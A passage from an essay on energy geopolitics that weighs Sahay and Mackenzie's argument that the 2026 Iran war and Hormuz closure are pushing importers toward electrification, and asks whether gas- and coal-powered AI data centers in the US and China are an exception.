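This gas construction is in tension with Sahay and Mackenzie's larger argument that high prices and insecure supplies are driving the world away from fossil fuels. They developed that argument in 2026, after the US and Israel went to war with Iran and Iran all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a fifth of the world's crude oil. In a March essay for Phenomenal World, they predicted "demand destruction", in which buyers cut back during a shortage and often never return. After the 1979 oil crisis, oil consumption fell by more than 10 percent, and cars became twice as efficient over the next decade.

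"Dawn of the Electric World Order", their May essay for Phenomenal World, adds that fossil fuel importers now have a better alternative. Three-quarters of the world's people live in countries that import more fossil fuel than they export, at a combined cost of $1.7 trillion a year. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars let those countries import equipment once instead of continually buying fuel.

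Sahay and Mackenzie disagreed about how strong the evidence was so far. In *US oil is not winning the Iran war*, an episode of their podcast, Sahay cited an estimate that every million electric cars sold cuts oil demand by 100,000 barrels a day, so a year's sales of 20 million would cut it by 2 million. This looks several times too high. A typical car burns perhaps 10 barrels of fuel a year, so a million of them burn about 27,000 barrels a day. Mackenzie was more cautious, pointing out that electrification takes time to reduce imports, and that China's record solar exports that March may have been partly due to companies rushing to ship before a tax rebate ended. In *Demand destruction*, an episode that includes an interview recorded before the war, the political economist Helen Thompson said oil demand might level off for a long time instead of falling quickly.

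The IEA's World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, partly supports them. Evans (2026) reports in Carbon Brief that many governments now see electrification as a way to secure their energy supply, and that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. But the main scenarios changed little from the previous year, despite the war, and the world is still heading for at least 2.4C of warming this century.

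The best reason to treat AI's gas boom as an American exception is that the US has plenty of its own gas, so a data center in Texas doesn't depend on tankers passing through Hormuz. Sahay and Mackenzie call the US an "energy island" for choosing fossil fuels while other countries move away from them. The boom is also small next to the global trend. According to REGlobal, emissions from the world's power plants were flat in 2025, and the IEA expects them to stay roughly flat through 2030, even with the new data centers.

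But the thesis assumes that buyers respond to prices, and AI developers hardly do. Expensive electricity is more likely to destroy a smelter's demand than a data center's. Like the US, China uses fossil fuels to power AI. Its data centers run mostly on coal. The IEA's *Energy supply for AI* projected that coal would remain their largest source of additional power through 2030, when it would supply almost 90 TWh more than in 2024. In the US, by contrast, renewables and nuclear power were expected to supply more than half of data centers' electricity by 2035.

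Burning gas on site is mainly an American practice, but AI runs on fossil fuels in other countries too. This is consistent with Sahay and Mackenzie's claim about energy security, since China mines most of its own coal and the US produces its own gas. But a country can follow their logic, cut its dependence on imported fuel and still run its data centers on coal.
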